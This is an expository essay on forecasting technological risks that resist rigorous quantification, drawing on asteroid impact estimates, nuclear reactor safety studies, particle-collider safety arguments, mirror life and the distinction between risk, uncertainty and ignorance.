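# Forecasting technological risks that cannot be rigorously quantified

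## The question and the basic terms

Forecasting technological risk means trying to work out what harm a technology could do, and how likely that harm is, before the technology exists or many people have it. Governments attempt this when they regulate, and laboratories sometimes do so before a dangerous experiment. How well it works depends heavily on the hazard. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will strike Earth, but nobody can calculate the chance of harm from a weapon or machine that has not been invented.

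The asteroid Bennu has a 1 in 2,700 chance of hitting Earth on 24 September 2182, according to NASA's *Bennu 2135/2182 orbits* (2021). NASA puts the total chance of an impact up to 2300 at about 1 in 1,750. Astronomers calculate these probabilities by fitting an orbit to all the observations they have, as NASA JPL's *Asteroid Watch* explains. At the start of December 2026, they knew of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids, and 2,221 objects had a calculated chance of impact above zero, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). The object 2026 WM3 joined that list at the end of November, and its impact probability began to fall before the month ended.

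Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life on Earth uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) calls mirror life hypothetical and puts the ability to create it at least a decade away. It also warns that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm to people, animals and plants, because immune systems evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria and might miss mirror ones. It gives no probability for this harm. There are no past mirror outbreaks to count, and no measurements to fit a model to, as there are for an orbit.

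Some of the missing information is biological, but much of it concerns whether and when people will try to create mirror life, which microbiology can't determine. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some scientists may go ahead despite the warnings, perhaps because they disbelieve them or think they can control the organism. Others might want it as a weapon.

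### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general problem very briefly in 2012, in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* on existential risk. (The institute was a research centre at Oxford University.) The passage answers a sceptical question: haven't people often predicted the end of the world? Bostrom agrees that they have, and that some of the failed predictions looked scientific. Then comes an argument of three sentences, which contains four claims:

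1. Strict and narrow scientific methods cannot assess the likelihood of many of the biggest risks.
2. One reason is that no rigorous method can foretell how people will use future technological capabilities.
3. It does not follow that powerful future technologies carry no risk.
4. Nor does it follow that attention belongs only to smaller risks that are easy to quantify.

(The words "one reason" are an interpretation. Bostrom sets the first two claims side by side without a "because", but it is hard to see what else the sentence about use is doing there.)

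The first three claims are about knowledge, specifically what the methods can establish and what anyone may conclude when they establish nothing. The fourth is about action, because giving a risk attention means spending money and researchers' time on it. A person could accept everything Bostrom writes about knowledge and still reject the claim about action, for instance because they think public funds should go only where somebody can measure the result. Following that rule would have serious drawbacks, but it isn't a logical mistake. Getting from "this danger may be real" to "we should work on it" requires a further premise about what matters and how to choose. Bostrom offers one elsewhere in the same FAQ, arguing that the future holds so much potential value that even a tiny reduction in the chance of losing it is worth a great deal. Bostrom says the moral assumptions behind this argument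 are widely but not universally held.

The claims about risk and attention each serve only to rule out a bad inference. They do not show that mirror life, nanotechnology, or advanced AI is dangerous. That conclusion would require separate evidence about the technology in question.

Bostrom's 2013 journal article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* makes nearly the same point more carefully. It says that much of the existential risk of the next century may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous statistical or scientific method can assign *precise* probabilities, and that a risk that is hard to quantify may still be far from negligible. The word "precise" leaves room for rough probabilities. Bostrom also gives a different supporting reason in this passage, based on track records. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which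 is decent evidence that they rarely wipe out a species like ours, but it has no such history with technologies that don't exist yet.

An existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, is one that threatens to extinguish Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. The four claims also apply to smaller risks. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as an example of a disaster that would fall short of the definition, since it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. Yet its likelihood depends on what a few governments decide in a crisis, and there are no earlier exchanges between nuclear powers from which to estimate a rate.

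### Frequencies and credences

The phrase "strict and narrow scientific methods" is loose, and the FAQ does not define it. It can reasonably be read to mean *narrow quantitative methods*, which derive a probability from observed frequencies or from a model tested against data. For example, a car insurer uses such a method when it prices a 20-year-old's policy from the claims of thousands of earlier 20-year-olds.

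The insurer's number is a *frequency probability*, the share of cases in which an event occurs over many comparable trials. If the 8:15 bus was late on 30 of the last 100 working days, the frequency probability of a late bus is 0.3. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 90% sure they locked their front door has a credence of 0.9 that it is locked, even though the door is already either locked or unlocked and there are no repeated trials to count. Philosophers treat the two as different interpretations of probability, and *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) discusses each separately.

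A credence can be as scientific as a frequency. The 1-in-2,700 chance that Bennu will hit Earth on 24 September 2182 expresses how uncertain the asteroid's path remains given the observations. It can't be a count of past hits, because the event can happen only once, so it is much more like the traveller's belief about the door than the record of the bus. It deserves trust because astronomers regularly check the model behind it against new observations. Other credences have almost no support, and the worry about mirror life is that any number for it would be much closer to these than to the Bennu estimate.

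Bostrom still wants credences to guide decisions. In his 2013 article, he takes the relevant probability to be roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence now available. For example, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave, the cave is unsafe for you even if it is empty. His 2002 paper makes a similar point about the first atomic explosion. Beforehand, there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom considers it an existential risk at the time because people had to decide with the knowledge they had.

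A fair objection to this way of talking is that the less physics a person knows, the more things that person cannot rule out, and the more "risks" there seem to be. Bostrom's appeal to a reasonable observer partly answers this, since an ignorant person's alarm doesn't count for much if better evidence is available. But no one can consult an ideally reasonable observer. In practice, we have to rely on experts who disagree, and the definition gives no procedure for settling their disagreements.

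### Capability and use

A *capability* is what a technology makes it possible to do. *Use* is what people, or systems acting for them, do with it. A kitchen knife can injure someone, but people nearly always use it to cut food, and you could not learn that by studying the steel.

Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that gaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. He also suggests that capabilities are easier to foresee than their uses. Engineers can sometimes use computer simulation and established physical law to show that a machine would work before anyone can build it. How people would use the machine depends on laws, institutions, individual choices and luck, among other things.

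For mirror life, capability and use are fairly easy to separate at first. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, recounts that the scientists who raised the alarm in December 2024 relied largely on existing experiments and established biology. They could therefore say a fair amount about what a mirror bacterium would be able to do. There is much less evidence about who might make one. BBC Science Focus quotes the United Nations' scientific advisory board as concluding in March 2026 that further progress could cut the cost and widen the range of actors who might try. If so, learning more about the capability could make its use harder to forecast, because each fall in cost adds people whose intentions forecasters would have to guess.

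The line is less clear for hazards that can spread on their own. A knife does nothing until someone picks it up, but an escaped mirror bacterium would spread without anyone choosing to spread it. Kalra and colleagues warn that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. For a hazard like that, the human choice to forecast is the decision to build it.

### Forecasts and scenarios

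A *forecast* states that something will happen, or how probable it is, in terms definite enough for someone to check later. "A 70 per cent chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow" is a forecast. A *scenario* is a structured account of how events could unfold, without the claim that they will. Parents who work out who will collect the children if the trains stop running are using a scenario without predicting a strike. Climate researchers insist on the difference. In a workshop report from the UN's climate science panel (IPCC, 2023), scenarios are plausible descriptions of how the future may develop and "neither predictions nor forecasts".

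Researchers are using both forecasts and tabletop exercises to study mirror life. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks the public whether any major international non-governmental research funder will adopt specific policies restricting or requiring oversight of mirror biology research by 31 December 2030. Forecasters answer with credences because there is no frequency to look up, and anyone will be able to check their accuracy by early 2031. A related project, RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, combines forecasting with a tabletop exercise in which experts discuss how events may unfold over the next ten years. The exercise can't be scored in the same way, since it may be useful even if those events never happen, for example by exposing a gap in the rules.

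However, the forecasting question is about funders' policies, so its answer won't show whether a mirror bacterium would kill people. Questions that someone can score within a few years tend to cover matters related to a hazard like this one, not the hazard itself, so a good record on them is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting the hazard.

### "Cannot be rigorously quantified"

This phrase is easy to hear as "nothing can be said", which is a much stronger claim and in most cases a false one. Bostrom's own FAQ keeps the two apart. The Future of Humanity Institute page contains a flat statement that no one can rigorously quantify the total level of existential risk, and the very next sentence reports that estimates of 10–20 per cent for this century are fairly typical among people who have examined the question. There is no contradiction, because Bostrom adds that the estimates rely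 heavily on subjective judgement and that the real risk could be substantially higher or lower. They are credences with little behind them. (They also come from people who chose to study the end of the world, and the worried are probably likelier to make that choice.)

A risk can be partly predictable even when no one can give it a reliable probability. Bostrom's 2009 essay treats predictability as a matter of degree, so we have some if we can rule out a single scenario or show that one person's credences are less reasonable than another's. Both are possible for mirror life. WHO rules out its arising from existing organisms, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse the handedness of every molecule at once. That leaves the laboratory as the way it could arise, which is very useful for a regulator to know and can be established without a probability estimate. It would also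 be unreasonable to give even odds to a living mirror bacterium by the end of 2027, because doing so would ignore nearly everything specialists have written about the obstacles.

Decisions need some prediction, but often a crude one is enough. In a paper on nanotechnology, Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz argue that preparing for the future requires knowledge, a capacity to learn, attention to the present and resilient institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom replies that each of these depends on prediction: lessons from the past help only if they will still apply, and someone has to judge which institutions will prove resilient. Bostrom is right, but Crow and Sarewitz are partly right too, since predicting that well-run hospitals will be useful is vastly easier than predicting the next epidemic.

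Suppose a research council has to decide whether to fund work on a mirror ribosome, the mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. According to WHO, some scientists think nobody should do this work. The council has to decide without a calculated probability of disaster. Would more data eventually supply that probability, or does the problem lack something that data cannot provide? How much should the council rely on experts' credences? How can it distinguish a danger supported by a serious argument from one that is merely frightening to imagine? And if two careful experts give probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand, what should it do with the application?

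## What quantitative risk methods need in order to work

People can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has recorded if they know enough about what would cause it. Nobody has recorded a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth, but astronomers know enough about asteroids to estimate how often one does. Nobody has recorded an outbreak of mirror bacteria either, but that alone doesn't prevent people from estimating its probability.

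### How often asteroids hit

*The threat from cosmic flotsam* (Boslough, 2024) reports that US government sensors detect objects a few metres wide exploding in the atmosphere several times a year. An object about 20 metres wide, like the one that injured more than a thousand people around Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, arrives about once in 50 years. One 10 kilometres wide, the size that killed the dinosaurs, arrives about once in 100 million years. The sizes roughly follow a *power law*: each tenfold increase in width cuts the number of objects by the same factor. Collisions produce this pattern because they keep breaking big asteroids into many smaller ones. Astronomers can therefore use the rate at which small objects arrive to estimate the rate for sizes that nobody has seen hit.

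Extending the line is risky, though, because it bends. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) estimates that objects over 10 metres wide arrive about every 40 years and objects over 140 metres about every 20,000. Extending that trend to 1 kilometre gives an interval of about 2 million years, but the paper's own estimate, based on counting asteroids in the sky, is about 640,000 years.

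Telescopes miss some asteroids, especially small, dark ones, so the count has to be corrected. The Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona detected more than 15,000 near-Earth objects between 2013 and 2022. To estimate how many it missed, Nesvorný and colleagues simulated asteroids on many kinds of orbit and calculated what share the survey would have detected. If it would have detected a quarter of the asteroids on a given kind of orbit, each real detection there represents about four asteroids. They also used infrared measurements to convert brightness into size, because a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. They estimated that there are 830 objects wider than a kilometre, give or take 60. Each has roughly a 2-in-1,000 chance of hitting Earth in a million years, and multiplying the two numbers gives an average of one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years.

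Suppose we round that to one impact per 500,000 years. Each year then has a 1 in 500,000 chance of an impact, and the chance of at least one in a century is

1 − (1 − 1/500,000)^100 ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%.

(For an event this rare, dividing 100 by 500,000 gives the same answer.) If the average interval between impacts were 640,000 years, the chance would be 0.016%, and the difference is unlikely to change any decision. The calculation assumes that impacts occur randomly at a steady rate, so Earth is never "overdue" for one.

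That figure is for a century about which you know nothing else. Astronomers now know where most of the largest objects are going, and Boslough estimates that surveys have cut the assessed toll from a few thousand deaths a year, averaged over very long periods, to about 100. Looking at an asteroid doesn't change its path. What fell was the credence that a large one is on its way. (Newer simulations of airbursts have pushed the other way, since they suggest that smaller asteroids than expected could cause a global catastrophe.)

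Some of the estimates still differ. Satellite records of fireballs, reviewed in *NEOMOD 2* (2023), imply that a 10-metre object hits Earth about once in 10 years, four times as often as the newer model predicts. Nesvorný and colleagues call this a problem and suspect that the cause is their assumption about how reflective small asteroids are. For objects over 140 metres, *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) estimates one impact in about 11,000 years, roughly twice the rate in *NEOMOD 3*. That estimate comes from a simulation of five million objects in which only three hit Earth, so a fourth hit would have raised the rate by a third. Errors of this size are tolerable, and astronomers know about them because they can measure the same quantity in more than one way.

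### 2024 YR4

The estimated chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth can change within days. In late 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide, and early calculations of its orbit allowed for an impact on 22 December 2032. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025) reports that NASA's estimate rose from 1.2% to 2.3%, then 2.6%, and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after, and 0.005% by 23 February.

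A sound estimate of impact risk usually rises and then falls in this way. On the day of the peak, the European Space Agency, or ESA (2025), whose own figure was 2.8%, explained that a rise was to be expected as knowledge of the orbit improved. For example, if the asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line 650,000 km long, with every point equally likely, and Earth, about 13,000 km across, sits on that line, the chance of a hit is 2%. If new observations rule out half the line and Earth is still on the other half, the chance doubles to 4%, only because astronomers know more. Further observations usually narrow the line until Earth is no longer on it, and the chance then drops to nearly zero.

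The estimated chance of a lunar impact then went through the same cycle. In late February 2025, the asteroid had a 1.7% chance of hitting the Moon, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). James Webb Space Telescope observations that May raised the chance from 3.8% to 4.3% (*The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, 2025). *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) used further Webb observations from February 2026 to show that the asteroid will pass about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre. It also rules out any collision with Earth in the next 100 years.

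A reader can check the 4.3% chance of a Moon impact from the published figures. Before the new images, the best estimate of the asteroid's position along one axis was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon only if the true value lay in a strip about 2,600 km wide, starting 8,500 km from that estimate. A bell curve with that centre and spread has about 4% of its area over the strip. The new images cut the standard deviation to 720 km and moved the best estimate to about 20,000 km, or 28 standard deviations, from the strip.

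Nothing suggests that the 3.1% estimate was a mistake. With a 3.1% chance of a hit, a miss was the likely outcome, so a single miss hardly tests the estimate. Webb provided a better test when it found the asteroid half a standard deviation from the position predicted from the old orbit. Three groups within the team measured the asteroid's position separately, using different methods, and their results agreed.

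### Fault trees and event trees

When a machine has rarely or never failed, engineers can't reliably estimate its failure rate from past failures. They instead use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which calculates the chance of a system failure by combining the probabilities of its component failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the two standard tools. A *fault tree* starts from a possible system failure and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from an initial mishap, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards, branching on whether each safety system succeeds or fails.

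Take a cooling system with two pumps, either of which can do the job alone. Each fails on demand with probability 1 in 100. The system fails only if both pumps do, and if their failures are independent, the chance is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose that something can disable both at once, say a flooded basement, with probability 1 in 1,000. The system fails if the basement floods *or* the pumps fail separately:

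1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011, or 1.1 in 1,000.

The shared cause has made failure 11 times as likely. Buying a third pump hardly helps, because it cuts the chance of separate failures to 1 in a million but leaves the flood where it was, so the total is still just over 1 in 1,000. Moving one pump upstairs would do far more. Analysts who leave the flood out of the tree get an answer that is wrong by a factor of 11, and nothing in their arithmetic will warn them. (A saboteur would go for the basement on purpose, and pump records can't tell you how likely that is.)

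An event tree uses this result. If a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the cooling system then fails in 1.1 of every 1,000 bursts, the fuel overheats about once in 900,000 reactor-years. If the containment building also fails in one in ten of those cases, a serious release of radioactivity happens about once in 9 million reactor-years, which is too rare to measure by observing reactors.

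### The Reactor Safety Study

The first large calculation of this kind was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Until then, officials had relied largely on opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that experts polled in 1957 put the chance of the worst accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, and that the Atomic Energy Commission admitted nobody would ever know the exact figure. The Atomic Energy Commission was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by NRC historian Tom Wellock, some officials wanted fault trees to prove to the public that reactors were safe.

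Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the work, which took 60 people three years. The study covered only large water-cooled reactors, the type then in commercial use in America. These had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record was reassuring, but it gave little evidence about the rate of an event that might happen once in 20,000 reactor-years. So the team drew event trees for thousands of accident paths and used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They had records for pumps, pipes and valves, and they added estimates for mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. To estimate deaths, they modeled 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

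The Reactor Safety Study's central estimate was one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for the 100 reactors expected by about 1980. The study estimated that most melts would kill nobody, and that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen at those 100 plants once in a million years, about as often as a meteor would kill that many people in an American city. It gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

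Critics attacked that last claim in particular. In 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which published its *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* the next year (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The group praised the method, but according to an NRC document on the findings, it couldn't determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the error bounds were "greatly understated". On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Robert MacNeil asked Lewis whether this meant the findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were. "That's exactly right," said Lewis. The NRC disowned the executive summary and, in a passage that the anti-nuclear group WISE International quotes, said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

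Not everyone thought the team had been too optimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., compared the Lewis report with reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the Rasmussen study's average was probably 12 times too high and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. People who disagreed about whether the risk estimate was too high or too low therefore agreed that Rasmussen's team had been overconfident.

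Two months after the NRC's retreat, in March 1979, about half the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Wellock argues that the accident rescued the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk, and both occurred. That is good evidence that the method can find weak points, but much weaker evidence about the estimated probability of a meltdown. American commercial reactors of the type in the study had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years by then, so the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2% on the team's central estimate and 10% at the top of its error range. One accident under those odds might be bad luck or might mean that the estimate was too low, and it would take several more accidents to tell which.

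Chernobyl, in 1986, doesn't test the estimate, because the study covered only American types of reactor and Chernobyl was a Soviet graphite-moderated design. Fukushima, in 2011, poses more of a problem for it. A tsunami knocked out the power supply, and three boiling-water reactors melted down at one site. If each reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down per year and the risks were independent, the odds of losing all three in one year would be 1 in 8 trillion. Rasmussen's team did not make this calculation, and they did consider floods and earthquakes at American plants. But Fukushima repeated the problem of the flooded basement on a much larger scale, with one flood causing several failures.

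### Four conditions

These cases suggest what a narrow quantitative method needs before anyone should rely on its probabilities.

Analysts have to be able to list the possible outcomes and how each could come about, because a fault tree adds up only the failures that they have included. Rasmussen's team thought it unlikely that they had missed an important accident, but conceded that there was no way to prove it. The process also has to be stable enough for past behaviour to be a guide. The team refused to scale their risk estimate up to the 1,000 reactors that some people expected by 2000, because those reactors would be different machines.

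Quantitative methods also need data, or a model tested against data, and errors have to show up in time for somebody to correct them. Having data does not guarantee that they will. An analyst can have excellent records of valves and still wait decades to learn whether the estimate for the whole plant was any good.

| Hazard | Can anyone list the outcomes? | Is the process stable? | Are there data or a tested model? | Does feedback correct errors? |
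|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts | Yes, though the damage from large ones is uncertain | Yes | Yes, both | Yes for orbits and small impacts |
| Car accidents | Yes | Mostly | Yes, from many thousands of claims | Yes, every year |
| Reactor meltdowns | Mostly, but without proof | Fairly, for one design | Good for parts, thin for whole plants | Fast for parts, slow for meltdowns |
| An uninvented technology | Some at best | No | No, except for the underlying science | Only after people build it |

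Car insurance works even though nobody understands the causes of each crash in detail. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that an insurer must choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases it treats as similar enough to the new one, such as drivers in the same city. They suggest that a different choice might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. If it charges young drivers too little, it loses money and discovers the mistake within a year or so.

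The asteroid estimate works without a single observed case because the same physics governs small and large objects. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the technique doesn't carry over to hazards that depend on technological progress and governance. That seems right, because nobody has given a reason to think that harmless laboratory accidents and a mirror-life catastrophe lie on the same power law.

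The answers in the table are matters of degree, and a reactor risk estimate with a wide error range is still far better than none. But an uninvented technology does badly in every column, and gathering more data wouldn't quickly fix that, because most of the relevant data doesn't exist until people have the technology. AI already exists but has some of the same problems. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, so it suits general-purpose AI poorly without a lot of adaptation.

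### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculation can meet all these conditions fairly well and still contain a mistake. *Model error* is the chance that the reasoning or model behind a risk estimate is itself wrong, and it matters most when the estimate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what you should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their answer is that the report gives you the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the figure you want is

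P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term covers disaster with the argument intact, and the second covers disaster when the argument has failed. Say that a sound argument implies one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance the argument is unsound, and that if it is unsound the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000001,

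or about one in ten million. That is 100 times the figure in the report, and about 99% of it comes from the second term. More decimal places in the original calculation would be no help at all. Had the report said 10% instead, the same allowance for error would barely have changed it.

Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 may be too low an estimate of the chance that a careful scientific argument is wrong. They cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2% of the drugs they give, even though they have strong reasons to be careful.

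None of this measures the error rate of risk assessments. Many of those slips wouldn't change a conclusion, and physicists checking a safety case have more time than a nurse on a night shift. On the other hand, journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody has noticed. The most relevant example is the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. Its designers understood the theory and knew what was at stake, but they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

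### The collider case

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many at higher energies, and that the Moon and stars have survived.

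For an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, one analysis used cosmic rays to put the strangelet risk below 2 in a billion per year. *Probing the Improbable* counts around 30 steps in that argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the risk the physicists had calculated. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the wider safety case. Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed anything else. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not been hiding a danger.

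The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, has more layers. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge. Similar black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside Earth instead of passing harmlessly through it, so Earth's survival would be evidence of safety. And if they did lose their charge, dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see. Disaster requires every layer to fail, which makes the case much stronger than a single chain of 30 steps. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of odds below 1 in 10^40. That cannot be right as an overall credence, because anyone's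 chance of having made a mistake is far higher.

Ord and colleagues then asked when the LHC's risk would be acceptable. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was, and wanted further analysis before anyone treated the safety report as conclusive.

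Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the last two inputs are themselves guesses, and that we have very little idea what probability to assign to disaster if the argument is flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so any estimate that allows for model error is partly a guess. In the worked case above, changing the 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million lowers the total to 2 in a billion, close to the original report's figure, while changing it to 1 in 100 raises the total to 1 in 100,000. The formula gives us good reason to distrust the figure of one in a billion, but we can't use it to determine which number should replace it.

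People can still make the second term smaller. A new argument that doesn't share the old one's weaknesses reduces the chance that both are wrong, and so does having separate teams repeat the work, as de Wit's colleagues did for 2024 YR4. Experience helps much less. The LHC began colliding protons in 2009 without destroying the Earth, but we would expect that whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

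## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In the collider case, people could say what they feared but had no well-grounded probability for it. With some technologies, people can't even say what might go wrong.

### Three conditions

Under *risk*, in the strict sense, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, they can list the outcomes but have no well-grounded probabilities for them. Under *ignorance*, they have not thought of some of the outcomes.

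A roulette wheel is the usual example of risk. A fair European wheel has 37 pockets, and the ball has a 1 in 37 chance of landing in each. Even this example is slightly simplified, because a real wheel might be worn or crooked. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that only textbook dice and coins are clear cases of known probability. Almost every real decision involves some uncertainty, but people treat some decisions as cases of risk because it is convenient.

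A bet on whether an army will use a known weapon in a given war is an example of uncertainty. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as an example of something with no calculable probability. "We simply do not know," he wrote. Suppose someone at the time had wanted to bet on whether armies would use poison gas on the battlefield if that war came. The outcomes were easy to list, provided the bettors agreed on whether tear gas counted. But the relevant evidence didn't provide a frequency. Armies had used gas heavily in the previous European war, most governments had since signed a treaty against it, and Italy had signed the treaty and then used gas in Ethiopia. The armies that later fought across Europe had large stocks of gas and hardly used them, but we can't tell from that whether 20% or 80% would have been a better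 estimate in 1937.

The harms of a technology that nobody has described are a case of ignorance. By definition, ignorance has no current examples, so the examples must come from past surprises. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerator coolants because they were neither flammable nor toxic. Even with the substance available to test, a careful analyst could have listed fire, poisoning and leaks, given each a well-founded probability, and still missed the damage to the ozone layer, which scientists first proposed in 1974.

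Knightian uncertainty takes its name from the economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain why businesses make profits. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight notes that a champagne producer who knows roughly what share of bottles will burst in the cellar can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like glass or labour. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can't do this, because there are too few similar decisions to count. The manufacturer has to rely on an estimate and on a judgement of how good that estimate is. Knight thought that this judgement affects what people do as much as the estimate itself.

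Knight did not think the boundary between risk and uncertainty was sharp. No two buildings are exactly alike, so even fire insurance involves some judgement, and almost every business decision resembles some other. Knight also briefly mentions ignorance, setting apart events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

Labels for these conditions can be confusing. Donald Rumsfeld, when he was US defence secretary, spoke of "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on severe uncertainty, Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) take known unknowns to be things with measurable probabilities, while other writers use the phrase for Knightian uncertainty.

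### Ellsberg's urn

If uncertainty is distinct from risk, it should affect how people choose. Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that it does, and that many reasonable people make choices from which nobody could infer a probability.

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and you can bet on its colour for a prize of £100.

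| Bet | You win if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 30 |
| II | black | 0 to 60 |
| III | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| IV | black or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II, and also prefer bet IV to bet III. Each time they pick the bet whose odds they know. Now try to find the probabilities behind these choices. Let r, b and y be a person's credences in red, black and yellow. If they prefer I to II because they think they are more likely to win, then

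r > b.

If they prefer IV to III for the same reason, then

b + y > r + y,

and taking y from both sides leaves b > r. No numbers satisfy both conditions. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because it is the same in every bet.

A *set* of probabilities can represent these choices. The urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, so there are 61 possible mixes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of such a set as a committee, and here each member is convinced of a different mix. They all agree that bet I has a 1/3 chance of winning and bet IV a 2/3 chance, but their estimates range from 0 to 2/3 for bet II and from 1/3 to 1 for bet III. A cautious person who judges each bet by its most pessimistic estimate will follow the common pattern, choosing I over II (1/3 against 0) and IV over III (2/3 against 1/3). No single probability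 fits both choices, because the lowest estimate for bet II comes from a member who thinks there are no black balls, and the lowest for bet III comes from one who thinks there are no yellow balls.

Keeping only the range for each colour, rather than the whole committee, would lose information. Black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, so adding the ranges would give bet IV a chance between 0 and 4/3. Every member of the committee gives it exactly 2/3, because each extra black ball means one fewer yellow. The philosopher Jake Chandler names Isaac Levi and Peter Walley among the champions of this approach.

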